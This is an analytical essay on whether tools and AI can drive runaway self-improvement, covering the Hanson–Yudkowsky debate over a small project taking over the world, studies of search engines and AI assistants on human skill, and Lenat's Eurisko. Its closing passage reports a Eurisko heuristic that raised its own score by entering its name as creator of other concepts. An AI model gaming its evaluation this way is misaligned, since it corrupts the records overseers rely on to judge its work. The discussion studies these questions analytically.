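In November 2008 Hanson used Engelbart's project to challenge people who expect a small AI project to outpace the rest of the world. His blog posts and Yudkowsky's replies appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. The company keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

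Loops in which tools help improve other tools are common, and Hanson counts them as a source of ordinary growth. Sometimes a set of tools improves together unusually fast, but this usually ends soon. He thinks at most three such episodes in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson thought Engelbart had come closest to carrying out UberTool's plan, though Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computers could help improve computer tools, knew in some detail what those tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Yet the tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

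Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had traveled forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. To be effective, most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small insights usually build up in a large community of people who make and use the tools. If Engelbart's team did not take off because it lacked those small insights, a small AI project should have the same problem. Hanson therefore asked why anyone who would not invest in UberTool should expect a single AI mind, or a small team of them, to improve itself fast enough to take over the world.

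The argument leaves open whether an AI could do this, but anyone who expects that it could has the burden of naming a relevant difference between the AI and Engelbart's team.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed if he had tried to be UberTool, but for reasons he thought would not apply to an AI.

Yudkowsky argued that most of the work of thinking takes place in brain processes that people can't observe and tools can't reach. A person can decide whether to say the word "apple", but she can't access the processes that let her picture an apple upside down. Cutting and pasting makes it easier to produce a text, but her brain still has to come up with good sentences and arguments. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the labor of writing went into using the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20 percent would really be 2 percent. Inventing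 better computer tools depends on the same brain processes. So even if a person looks 20 percent more productive, the part of her work that could lead to further improvements gains 2 percent at most, and k is far below 1.

The factor of ten is an assumption, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper. Engelbart discussed unconscious processing in his report and wrote that nobody knows how the mind builds up its understanding, but he argued that researchers could still find out by experiment which tools and methods help. The two men disagree about what limits people. Engelbart thought it unlikely that a person's effectiveness was "intelligence limited", and expected gains comparable to those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailboats. If he was right, the same brain could do far more with better tools and methods, but these would soon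 stop helping if the hidden processes are already the bottleneck. The laboratory's record fits Yudkowsky's view better, though nobody measured how much of its work the tools affected.

Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart had imagined users as capable as himself. No software has ever turned an average user into Engelbart, and Yudkowsky doubted that anything short of rewiring the brain would. Most toolmaking is more like the development of the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista. Forty-three people had input, debated for more than a year, and produced an unimpressive menu and a couple of hundred lines of code. This is a good reason to doubt that the gains would spread widely, but a weaker objection to the original plan, which only needed a handful of capable people to become better than they already were.

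The rest of the reply argues that a small group depends heavily on everyone else's progress. If a group creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own productivity speeds that progress up by only 0.5 percent. Such a small gain is easy to lose. Yudkowsky estimated that companies and universities routinely put obstacles in front of their scientists that waste more than 10 percent of their potential. Engelbart's team could not use NLS to improve the chips it bought or to make its electricity cheaper. But Yudkowsky did not think the team would have taken off even if it had made its own chips and power, because he thought the gain from using computers to make computers was too weak to keep k above 1.

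He gave another example, in which a 50 percent boost leads to a further 10 percent and then 1 percent. In a laboratory of 45 people, that would be like hiring about 27 more. In Yudkowsky's example, the outside world has a thousand times as many people as the group.

The two discounts also multiply. If only a tenth of an apparent 20 percent gain applies to the creative work, and the group creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, that progress speeds up by 0.02 percent.

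An AI might avoid both discounts, because improving an AI means improving the thinking itself, and a good enough AI could take over more and more of the intellectual work that a human team has to get from outsiders. Yudkowsky's point about outsiders is close to Hanson's explanation of why Engelbart failed, so they disagree mainly about whether an AI would depend on outsiders as much as a human team does. Hanson said he did not see why earlier successes should help an AI win the next round more than they help a team of people with tools.

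Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with an imaginary mouse that raises its user's IQ by one point with every click. He wrote that there might have been cause for alarm if Engelbart had built one. A real mouse helps people carry out their ideas, whereas this one would improve their minds. However, the example is more about access to the brain than about feedback. Each click adds one point however clever the user is, so her IQ rises in a straight line. The process feeds back only if she uses her higher IQ to speed it up, for example by building a mouse that adds two points per click.

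### How much a computer helps an office worker

Yudkowsky had suggested that a computer gives people a 10 percent advantage in solving various problems. Hanson asked whether he really thought an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10 percent more productive than one with 1950 tools and no computer, "even at the task of creating better computer tools".

Yudkowsky answered that he had meant 10 percent as a generous estimate of how much computers enhance intelligence. He accepted that they help far more with some tasks, such as integrals that have no exact formula, but he counted only gains that could be reinvested in making better tools, which excluded office work. He also pointed out that some programmers still strongly preferred Emacs, a text editor operated mostly from the keyboard, and he doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.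 He thought any delay would come mostly from fewer people using computers, and so less investment in them.

This argument fits office work better than toolmaking. A clerk who handles more invoices a day does not improve the software, but the members of Engelbart's laboratory worked on tools all day, so their productivity gains could help them build better tools. The mouse is also only one tool. Without it, programmers would still have compilers, editors and simulations, none of which were available to Hanson's worker of 1950. Nobody could design a modern chip without a computer, so 10 percent looks much too low for this kind of work.

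Some anecdotes from the debate suggest that computers help less than people suppose. A science-fiction author told Yudkowsky that he had returned to his typewriter because the word processor tempted him to revise too much. One reader, a former office worker, guessed that colleagues with computers had been about a third as productive as their grandparents' generation, because they produced many approximate solutions and chose one for political reasons instead of working out the correct one. But these anecdotes are about writing and office work, so we can't infer from them how much computers help people build better computers.

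Even if Hanson is right about the size of the gain, it doesn't imply an explosion. A tenfold increase in toolmakers' productivity between 1950 and 2008 would mean average growth of about 4 percent a year.

But a gain of that size would weaken the argument from hidden labor. Under Amdahl's law, tools can make a job ten times as fast only if they speed up at least 90 percent of it, so the parts of thinking that tools can't reach could make up no more than a tenth of the job. The comparison is rough because toolmakers in 2008 did many things that nobody in 1950 would have attempted by hand. Still, the more computers have helped toolmakers, the more Yudkowsky has to attribute Engelbart's failure to his team's dependence on outsiders.

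### Whether the internet is Engelbart's tool

Some readers of the debate objected that Engelbart had more or less succeeded. In their view, the internet, Google and the rest of modern computing are the UberTool, built by many people instead of one team and available to everyone. Yudkowsky half agreed, writing that computer mice did take over the world, but as part of a broad, slow process that blended into ordinary economic growth. UberTool was supposed to pull ahead of everyone else, so this process doesn't support the UberTool scenario. The process could still be a kind of explosion if the system in question is civilization as a whole, as *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* maintains.

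Engelbart did not think the world had adopted his plan. He and Lehtman wrote in *Working Together* that personal computers had tremendously increased individual productivity and creativity, but had set back the tools for groups that people had developed on older, shared computers. In his 1986 history he complained that he constantly heard how smart computers would become, and too little about how people could change their skills and methods to use them. When someone asked him in 2010 how many of his ideas had become reality, he half-jokingly answered "3.6%", according to Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart*.

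Search engines provide only part of what Engelbart planned. They give people fast access to documents but no tools for rebuilding the search engine, and most users get little or no training in how to use it well. Programmers are closer to what he had in mind, because they can write new tools for themselves and share them.

The spread of the internet is therefore a poor test of Engelbart's regenerative loop, which he expected to come from redesigning tools, methods and training together. But his own laboratory worked on the full plan for about a decade, so his defenders can't say that nobody has tried it.

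### Small teams and tools

The laboratory's history is better evidence about small teams than about tools. The laboratory had a years-long head start in an unusually general technology, and its members used their own system for their work from 1966. They still did not pull ahead of the rest of the world, and much of the later progress in personal computing came from Xerox PARC and elsewhere.

Engelbart's project is a flawed test even of small teams. UberTool would have kept its tools secret, but Engelbart offered NLS to other laboratories and for years lent out prints of a film of the 1968 demonstration. A change in sponsors' priorities and quarrels among the staff could also have stalled the project even if its tools were improving quickly. But if NLS had been making its programmers dramatically faster every year, they would probably have noticed, and Engelbart would have found funding more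 easily.

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's explanations imply different outcomes for a larger group. If the team mainly lacked small insights from other people, similar tools should improve much faster in a large community. If most of the labor is hidden in the brain, tools won't make each member much more inventive, however large the community is.

Computer tools improved enormously once millions of people were making and using them. This supports Hanson's view of what small teams lack, but it does not show that the tools made each toolmaker more inventive, because the number of toolmakers also grew. Separating the two effects would require measuring how much more each toolmaker achieved because of better tools, after allowing for the easiest improvements having already been made.

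A person with a search engine is in a weaker position than Engelbart's team, because very little of what she gains from the search engine helps her improve it. How far she gets therefore depends on how much of her thinking a search engine can improve.

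## What search engines and other aids do for the people who use them

Suppose the searcher wants to know how many days to leave between practice sessions. If she finds the answer in minutes with a search engine, when a library would have taken half an hour, she has made a task gain, meaning that the work goes faster or better while she has the aid. If she can afterwards do something without the search engine that she couldn't do before, she has made a personal gain. If her next improvement to her methods or tools is now easier, she has made a reinvestable gain, the only kind that adds to the feedback factor k.

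A gain can be of more than one kind. A programmer who writes code faster with a better editor has made a task gain, which is also reinvestable if the code is for the editor itself. Someone who learns French from websites has made a personal gain, but it may not help her make further improvements. Task gains are the easiest to measure because one session is enough.

### Answering questions faster

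Chen, Jeon and Kim (2010), in *A Day without a Search Engine*, compared searching the web with searching a university library. They took a random sample of queries that people in the United States had typed into a major search engine on one day in May 2009. They dropped the queries that made sense only online, such as attempts to reach a particular website, and had graduate students turn the rest into questions, which left 305 questions for the experiment. Half of the 244 participants searched for answers, and each of the others followed one searcher and kept a log. Each searcher got five questions and earned more for better answers. Some searched the web at a computer, while the rest used the reference room and stacks of a University of Michigan library and could consult a librarian twice.

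The web searchers answered 99.7 percent of the questions and the library searchers 90.2 percent. On the 275 questions both groups answered, searches averaged 7 minutes on the web and 22 in the library. The published version, Chen, Jeon and Kim (2013), adds questions people had sent to the Internet Public Library, a reference service. Those took 9 minutes on the web and 19 in the library, and independent raters thought the library's sources for them were better overall. Factual answers from the web were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the library.

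This is a large gain, but it applies only to looking things up. If a person spends a tenth of her working time on this, Amdahl's law implies that cutting each lookup from 22 minutes to 7 makes her work about 7 percent faster overall. Instant answers would make it 11 percent faster, so she already has most of the speedup that better searching could give her.

That calculation may understate the benefit, because it assumes she asks the same questions either way. People with a search engine look up many things they would never have gone to a library for. Chen and her colleagues fixed the questions in advance, so their experiment could not measure this. Each participant also came for only one session, so we don't know whether the searchers learned anything that would have helped them the next time.

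There is some evidence that search aids might make people better at searching. *Platform Information Provision and Consumer Search* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied a tool that suggested searches to some customers of a shopping platform and was withheld from others for a long period. At first the tool had no effect on orders or spending. Over time, the customers who had it bought more because their searches became more effective, not because they put more effort into using the platform. Part of the effect came from the suggestions, and part from customers learning to search better on their own.

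A search aid can therefore make its user better at searching. This is an improvement in the person, and someone who relies on searches to improve themselves can use it to improve further. The example is modest, since the customers were learning to find products and nobody examined whether those who became better at searching went on to find better ways to search.

### Scientists who gained or lost access

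Scientists are a stronger test than shoppers or paid participants because they work for years on problems where one result helps with the next. Several groups of economists have studied what happened when scientists gained or lost access to a network or search engine at work.

BITNET, an early network that let universities exchange e-mail, started in 1981 and spread from campus to campus over the following decade. Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, matched the dates on which 430 American institutions joined against the publication records of 3,771 life scientists. On average, access to BITNET did not significantly change how many papers a scientist published or the standing of the journals they appeared in. But output rose by 13 percent for women, by about 16 percent for scientists 9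 to 14 years past their doctorate, and by 17 percent at universities ranked 26th to 50th. Scientists at the top 25 universities published no more than before, though in journals with an impact factor about 11 percent higher.

The published version, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, covers 3,114 scientists and reports a positive effect of BITNET overall. This average effect is probably small, since it does not appear in the other version of the study. In both versions, women and people outside the elite universities gained more than others.

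These scientists seem to have gained largely by reaching other people. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008), in *Restructuring Research*, studied seven leading engineering journals and found that middle-ranked universities benefited most from BITNET, mainly by collaborating more with top-ranked ones. The effect was greatest for pairs in the same place. They suggest that easier communication let researchers specialize and divide the work. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors with university connections patented substantially more after BITNET arrived, and that new teams of inventors accounted for the increase. Such a network increases what a group can do, but it would have done little for a scientist working alone.

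In 2010, after a dispute over censorship and hacking, people in mainland China lost access to Google's search engine, which had held about 40 percent of the market. Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, compared 1,141 economists at mainland universities with 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan, who kept their access. They chose economists because economics needs little equipment, so access to information should matter more. Relative to the comparison group, the mainland economists published 28 percent less and received 30 percent fewer citations, with credit for each paper split among its coauthors. Economists with foreign coauthors, who could get information through them, lost only 20 percent of their output, while the most-cited quarter lost almost 40 percent.

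A 28 percent drop is surprisingly large. It means the same paper took about 39 percent more time. If every search had taken three times as long, as in the library experiment, economists would have lost that much only if they had been spending almost a fifth of their research time on searches. They also still had Baidu, the Chinese search engine with most of the rest of the market. Hussinger and Palladini point out that Baidu favored Chinese-language results, so losing Google may have changed which ideas the economists found as well as how fast they found them. Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the great firewall*, report something similar for Chinese inventors, who searched less in technologies far from their own after a wider block of Google in 2014.

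The timing also raises doubts, because output fell in the first year and economics journals usually take many months to accept a paper. Hussinger and Palladini attribute the early fall to delays in papers that were in their last rounds of review. But the cause may be something else that changed for mainland economists in 2010.

If the estimate is right, though, the years after 2010 provide weak evidence against feedback. If Google had been making economists steadily better at research, those who lost it should have fallen further behind each year. Instead, the gap opened at once and then faded, as it would if they had lost a task gain and then found other ways to get what they needed. By 2015, about a quarter of the people surveyed at one leading Beijing university could regularly get around the block. The evidence is weak because such workarounds could also have hidden some feedback.

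Companies seem to have recovered less well. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* reports a large and lasting fall in the amount and quality of innovation at Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge. The gap would have to keep widening to point to a reinvestable gain, because a lasting gap can also come from firms missing a task gain every year.

### Memory for things one can look up

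The best-known experiments on how search engines affect their users are about memory. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four of them in *Science* in 2011. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who expected it to save the statements later recalled fewer than those who expected it to erase them. In another, people remembered where to find a piece of information better than the information itself.

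The failed replications often cited against this work were of a different experiment in the same paper. In that experiment, participants answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colors of words on a screen. After hard questions, they were slower to name the color of words like "Google". Sparrow, Liu and Wegner inferred that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet, and that this thought distracts them from the color.

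In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated 21 experiments from the two journals. They took the first experiment in each paper that had found a significant effect, which in Sparrow's paper was the one with the colored words. They ran it with 234 participants and found no significant effect. Sparrow later objected that they had changed the design. Her participants had memorized a new six-digit number before every word, while theirs kept one number in mind for a whole block.

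Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop*, then ran a version that followed Sparrow's comments, with a new number for each word and newer internet terms. He tested 117 people and analyzed the 89 aged 44 or younger, because the original participants had been students. After hard questions, they took an average of 821 milliseconds to name the color of an internet word and 825 to name the color of another word. He calculated that the data were five times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did. So the idea that hard questions automatically bring the internet to mind looks doubtful. Neither replication tested whether people remember less of what they expect to find again.

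*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) combined 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants in total. It reports a moderate average effect and finds that people who already knew more were less susceptible. The average is hard to interpret because it mixes memory tests with measures of brain activity, online behavior and people's confidence in their own intelligence. The separate results ranged from 0.85 standard deviations in one direction to 4.38 in the other, and an effect as large as 4.38 raises doubts about the study that produced it. It is plausible that people remember less when they expect to have access to the information, but this average is not a reliable estimate of how much less.

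### When a gain disappears without the tool

A person who remembers where to find a fact but not the fact itself does worse on a test without her computer. This is a loss if the test is meant to measure the person alone. She and the computer together may have lost nothing, because she can look up the fact in a few seconds and has used the time she would have spent memorizing it for something else.

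The same reasoning applies to gains in ability. Chip designers would lose most of their advantage over the designers of 1950 if someone took away their computers, but the next generation of chips still depends on that advantage. An AI system would also do badly without most of its chips, and nobody concludes that it lacks the abilities it has with them. The argument about gains requires only that the tool is available in the next round of improvement and that the person can still use it well. Philosophers who defend the extended-mind thesis go further and count some tools as part of the mind.

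The first of those requirements can fail, as the economists in China found. The second can fail if using the tool weakens an ability the loop depends on. If the searcher forgets the date of a battle, she can look it up, and the date has no bearing on how she learns. Forgetting what she has read about how memory works would be worse, because she would no longer notice when a study method contradicted it, and she can't search for a contradiction she doesn't suspect. So the memory experiments matter to the loop only where people forget things they needed to have in mind already, and trivia is very unlikely to be among them.

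Nearly every loop of this kind requires a person to judge her own knowledge. She has to decide what to work on next, and she will stop practicing too early if she thinks she has learned something she has only found. Nine experiments by the psychologist Matthew Fisher with Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil, published in 2015, suggest that searching encourages this mistake. After looking up explanations online, people gave higher ratings to their ability to explain unrelated things. Fisher interprets this to mean that people count information on the internet as their own knowledge.

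Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the result in four further experiments. Participants who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain more highly than those who read the same explanations without searching, so the extra confidence must have come from something about the search.

These ratings would be less mistaken if they described the person together with the search engine, since she could look up the unrelated things too. The distinction matters more for a loop that includes practice, because a person can find instructions for a skill without having the skill. The experiments measured only ratings, not whether inflated confidence makes people choose worse projects or give up practice sooner. Those effects, unlike the ratings themselves, would change k.

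### Skills after help from AI

People who use a search engine still have to read what they find, whereas AI models can do the reading and much of the work for them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that people often learn less as a result.

infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) summarizes seven experiments in which Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared language models with web search. Thousands of people learned about a practical subject, such as planting a vegetable garden, from either a language model or ordinary Google links, and then wrote advice about it. Those who used the model spent less time on what they found and reported shallower knowledge, even when the facts were identical. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like everyone else's. By these measures they ended up knowing less, so their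 faster learning does not count as a task gain.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a skill closer to toolmaking. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The programmers who had used the assistant learned less, averaging 50 percent on the quiz compared with 67 percent for the others, and the gap was widest on questions about debugging. They had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance.

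The programmers who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. But they chose how to use it, and the more curious ones might have scored better anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether the slower learners would have caught up within a few weeks of ordinary work.

Experienced people may lose skills after they start using an AI tool. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four centers in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out polyps during some colonoscopies. It compared 1,443 examinations that experienced doctors carried out without the system, before and after its introduction. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent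 of these patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 percent, a fall of about a fifth. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

This loss of skill is plainly bad for a patient whose doctor has no AI that day. Whether it harms an improvement loop depends on where the loop uses the skill. If the AI is used in every examination and never needs correcting, doctors no longer need to spot polyps unaided. But developers generally rely on doctors to label the images used to train these systems, so if those doctors have become worse at spotting polyps, the next version will be trained on worse labels. Similarly, the programmers may not need to understand the library if they only want a finished program, but they do if they have to find faults in the assistant's code, and the assisted group did worst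 at debugging.

An invented example shows how such a loss could add up. Suppose each new version of a tool takes 40 hours of coding and 10 hours of checking, and an AI assistant cuts the coding to 10 hours, so that a version takes 20 hours instead of 50. If the toolmaker then gets so out of practice that checking takes 10 hours longer with each version, the versions take 20, 30, 40 and 50 hours, and by the fourth the assistant no longer saves her any time. If checking instead rises once to 20 hours and stays there, each version takes 30 hours and she keeps most of the gain. The outcome depends on whether skills keep eroding or settle at a lower level, and a single quiz or a comparison of two periods can't distinguish these cases.

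### An experiment that would measure the feedback

Almost none of these studies follows people as they repeatedly improve a tool and work with the improved version. The trial on the shopping platform ran long enough for people to learn, but the customers could not change the tool. The records of scientists cover decades, but they count papers, and most papers don't improve the network or search engine that helped their authors. These studies can therefore show roughly how large a gain is, but not how much of that gain the user can use to produce the next one.

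Short studies would struggle to measure k, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's, even if they tried. Suppose the first round makes people 10 percent more productive. After two rounds the total gain is 19 percent if k is 0.9 and 21 percent if k is 1.1, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between people. After ten rounds the totals are 65 percent and 159 percent.

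A suitable experiment might recruit a few hundred programmers, since programmers can change their own tools, and run for ten two-week rounds. In each round, they would spend most of the time improving the software and methods they work with, then take a timed test. The test would have to ask for a specified improvement to a tool, because a test on unrelated work would measure only a task gain. The organizers would prepare many of these test tasks in advance, have outsiders check that they were about equally hard, and assign them in random order.

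The experiment would compare three groups. The first would keep its improved tools from round to round. The second would put in the same effort but return to the original tools at the start of every round, keeping only what its members had learned. The third would use the original tools throughout and only take the tests, to show how much people improve through practice at the tests alone. If the first group pulled steadily further ahead of the second, better tools would be helping to make better tools. If the second pulled ahead of the third, people would be learning something from improving the tools that helped them even without the improved versions.

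At the end, the organizers could give newcomers the tools that the first group built, and return the first group to the original tools. If the newcomers did nearly as well as the first group had, the gain would have come mostly from the software. If the newcomers did badly and the first group stayed fast on the original tools, the gain would have come mostly from the people. If the gain appeared only when the first group used its own tools, it would have come from the combination, as Engelbart expected.

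The programmers would have to work with a fixed set of outside software, including any AI models, for all twenty weeks. Otherwise a new model released in week eight would look like feedback. The results would apply only to people who can rebuild their tools. If the participants used an ordinary search engine instead, going back to the original tool every round would make no difference, because none of them could have altered it.

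## Programming capacity: which parts the combination can change

Programming capacity is a system's ability to change the parts that produce its intelligence. These parts are brain circuits in a person, and code and model weights in an AI system. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine its responses. A programmer with an editor has more programming capacity than a person with an ordinary search engine, because the programmer can rebuild the editor but the person can't rebuild the search engine.

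A person with tools might change what she knows, how she works, the code of her tools, and the machinery that does the thinking. Anyone who can read a book on study techniques can change the first two. Changing a tool's code takes skill and usually permission. The machinery is the hardest to change, and for a person with a search engine it is almost entirely her brain.

### Five levels

In the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky sorted the causes behind any solved problem into five levels. From the surface to the root, they are:

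- The object level, a specific problem such as building a bridge.
- Knowledge, such as how gravity works.
- Metaknowledge, meaning discoveries about how to make discoveries. Science is his main example.
- The cognitive level, the work of the brain's circuitry, most of which people can't observe in themselves.
- The metacognitive level, the process that built the circuitry. For people this is natural selection. For an AI it is the programmers, and at some point perhaps the AI itself.

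He called the boundaries between levels semi-arbitrary, and tools don't belong to a fixed level. Someone who builds a calculator solves an object-level problem. Once she relies on it for arithmetic, it does work that her brain used to do, so it belongs to the cognitive level if we count her and the calculator as one system.

An AI that solves an ordinary programming problem can sometimes use the solution to change how it thinks. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI is asked for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If the AI stores its own memories by the old method, it can install the new one and think differently from then on. A neuroscientist who worked out a better algorithm for human memory could not install it in her own brain.

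### What different users can change

A person who only types queries into a search engine can change what she knows, how she studies and how she phrases her questions, but the search company controls the index of pages and the ranking of results.

A person who learns to write scripts can have a program run twenty versions of a search query, discard the duplicate results and schedule what she has read for review. She can also write scripts that help her write and test other scripts, so she can use part of what she gains to improve her tools. But her scripts can't change the search engine or make it return pages missing from its index, and she still has to understand what they retrieve.

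An engineer who works on the search engine can change how it ranks results, and she benefits from her improvements whenever she looks something up at work. This is close to what Engelbart wanted for his laboratory. The benefit is small if she spends little of her day looking things up, and the improvements don't change the brain she uses to devise the next ranking method.

By 2026, people who couldn't program could change code too, by telling a coding agent what they wanted. A coding agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it write and run programs. In Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard recounts typing a request into his phone on a walk and having a working website before he reached home. People can also ask for tools that might help them think better. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents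 can build other agents from requests in ordinary language, modify existing ones without breaking them, and tune them toward a measurable goal. Someone with no programming training could ask for an AI research assistant suited to her way of working, then ask for changes as she noticed its faults.

She can't read the code, so she has to judge each change by its results or trust the agent's account of it. The company that trained the model usually keeps the weights private. If the weights are public, she could have the agent retrain the model, but only with the computing power she can afford and toward a goal she knows how to test.

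A person with a brain-computer interface gets a faster or more direct connection to her tools. If she has the skill and the access, she can improve the software that decodes her brain signals. But an interface that only reads signals saves her typing without speeding up the thinking that comes before it. To change her thinking, an interface would have to alter what her neurons do.

### Changing an adult brain

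Learning physically changes the brain. In a 2011 study, Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire scanned trainee London taxi drivers before and after they spent years memorizing the city's streets. The trainees who qualified had gained gray matter at the back of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory for places, while those who failed had not. The gain was specific to the task, as the qualified drivers knew London better than the comparison group but did worse at recalling a complicated drawing.

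Attempts to train thinking in general have had the same trouble. In a 2010 study by Adrian Owen and colleagues, 11,430 people practiced mental exercises online for six weeks. They got better at the exercises, but the researchers found no evidence that this carried over to other tests, even closely related ones. Such practice does little for the searcher's loop unless the exercise is itself part of how she improves.

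Drugs meant to improve thinking have small effects on healthy adults. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Carl Roberts and colleagues found an average benefit of about 0.2 standard deviations from methylphenidate (Ritalin) and about 0.1 from modafinil, a narcolepsy drug. In a 2023 experiment by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues, 40 people solved puzzles about packing the most valuable items into a limited space. They put in more effort on stimulants but chose their moves less well. Even a better drug would give only a one-time gain unless it helped people find a still better one.

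Implants have mainly restored lost abilities. In 2023 two research groups each reported an implant that turned a paralyzed woman's attempts to speak into text, one at 62 words a minute and the other at 78, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Robert Hampson and colleagues came closer to changing thought in 2018. In epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, they recorded the firing patterns that went with successful memories, then stimulated the same region with similar patterns. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35 percent. Many people with epilepsy have memory problems, so the gain might be smaller in a healthy brain.

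None of these methods gives people what a programmer has: a readable description of the system, the ability to make one specific change, and a way to undo it. Yudkowsky expected AI to become superintelligent before people could modify brains this way. Changing genes would affect the next generation instead. He thought a generation with an average IQ of 140 would transform society, but he did not expect an explosion, partly because each round would take about 18 years.

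### Whether only deep changes are recursive

Yudkowsky used "recursion" to mean an AI redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. Hanson asked why he reserved the word for changes to mental architecture. Hanson argued that many important innovations let people deliberately improve something they had previously just inherited, and that each such innovation creates more ways for everything else to grow. Writing, for example, let people revise long arguments, and science let them improve their methods of inquiry.

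Yudkowsky had partly answered this objection in the post that prompted it. He drew the levels as a tree in which changes nearer the root affect everything below them. A fact about gravity helps with bridges and a few other things. A better scientific method helps people find many such facts, and better brain circuitry would help them improve their methods, find facts and build bridges.

He thought people underrate the cognitive level because they rarely see it vary. Human brains share much the same design, so differences in achievement seem to come from knowledge and method. He suggested comparing humans with chimpanzees instead. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, yet people can build things far more complex than anything chimpanzees make.

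Hanson later restated the disagreement as one about which abstractions are more useful, since anyone can describe a new thing as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar. Yudkowsky replied that a description too coarse to include the feedback loop is a poor basis for predicting what the loop will do.

Hanson was right that writing and science count as recursive self-improvement, because they made further improvements easier. Yudkowsky's own history of progress supports this. In it, knowledge helped produce more knowledge with a feedback factor above 1, and science and professional specialization changed the exponents of progress, while human brains stayed roughly constant. So on his account, a system can keep accelerating without access to the machinery that does its thinking.

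But Yudkowsky was right to distinguish changes at the cognitive level from other changes, because only they can speed up the brain's share of the work. A deeper change does not necessarily have a larger effect, though. Ritalin acts directly on the brain but does far less for a person's intellectual life than learning to read.

He went further and predicted that a loop closed at the root would almost certainly either fizzle out or explode, because only exactly the right law of diminishing returns would produce anything in between. But in the rate equation, any returns exponent between 0 and 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes.

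### Eurisko

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could change far more of itself than any person can. It followed his earlier program AM (Automated Mathematician), which began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding new concepts. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that AM discovered arithmetic, prime numbers and a version of Goldbach's conjecture. After its first 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent.

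Lenat had written AM's heuristics for sets, but the program had moved on to exploring numbers. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown traced AM's limits to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared.

In Eurisko, Lenat made heuristics one of the subjects the program explored. Heuristics could modify other heuristics, including the ones that produced new heuristics. For example, a rule to investigate extreme cases led to a rule to investigate cases close to the extremes.

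*EURISKO* (1983) explains that this access was of little use until Lenat changed the form of the heuristics. AM had worked by making small changes to short pieces of LISP code, which often produced a sensible mathematical concept because LISP is so closely related to mathematics. Similar changes to a heuristic almost always produced a useless rule, or something worse. Lenat therefore designed a language that spread each heuristic over dozens of labeled slots, so that a small change was usually meaningful. He also let Eurisko edit the code that controlled its own operation, but its edits always caused bugs. A person who gained access to her neurons would face a similar problem, because neurons aren't labeled.

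Eurisko's best-known success came from a human-tool combination. In the war game Traveller, players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat gave Eurisko 146 concepts from the game and had it simulate about 10,000 battles. He left it running overnight, and in the mornings he encouraged promising ideas and weeded out mistakes. The resulting fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, won the 1981 national championship. Lenat won again in 1982 under new rules. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40 percent, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

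A program that can edit everything, including its record of what works, may improve that record without getting better at its task. Lenat's supervision also caught this problem in Eurisko, which scored each heuristic's worth. He noticed one heuristic whose score kept rising. According to Johnson, all it did was find the most valuable new concepts and enter its own name as their creator.

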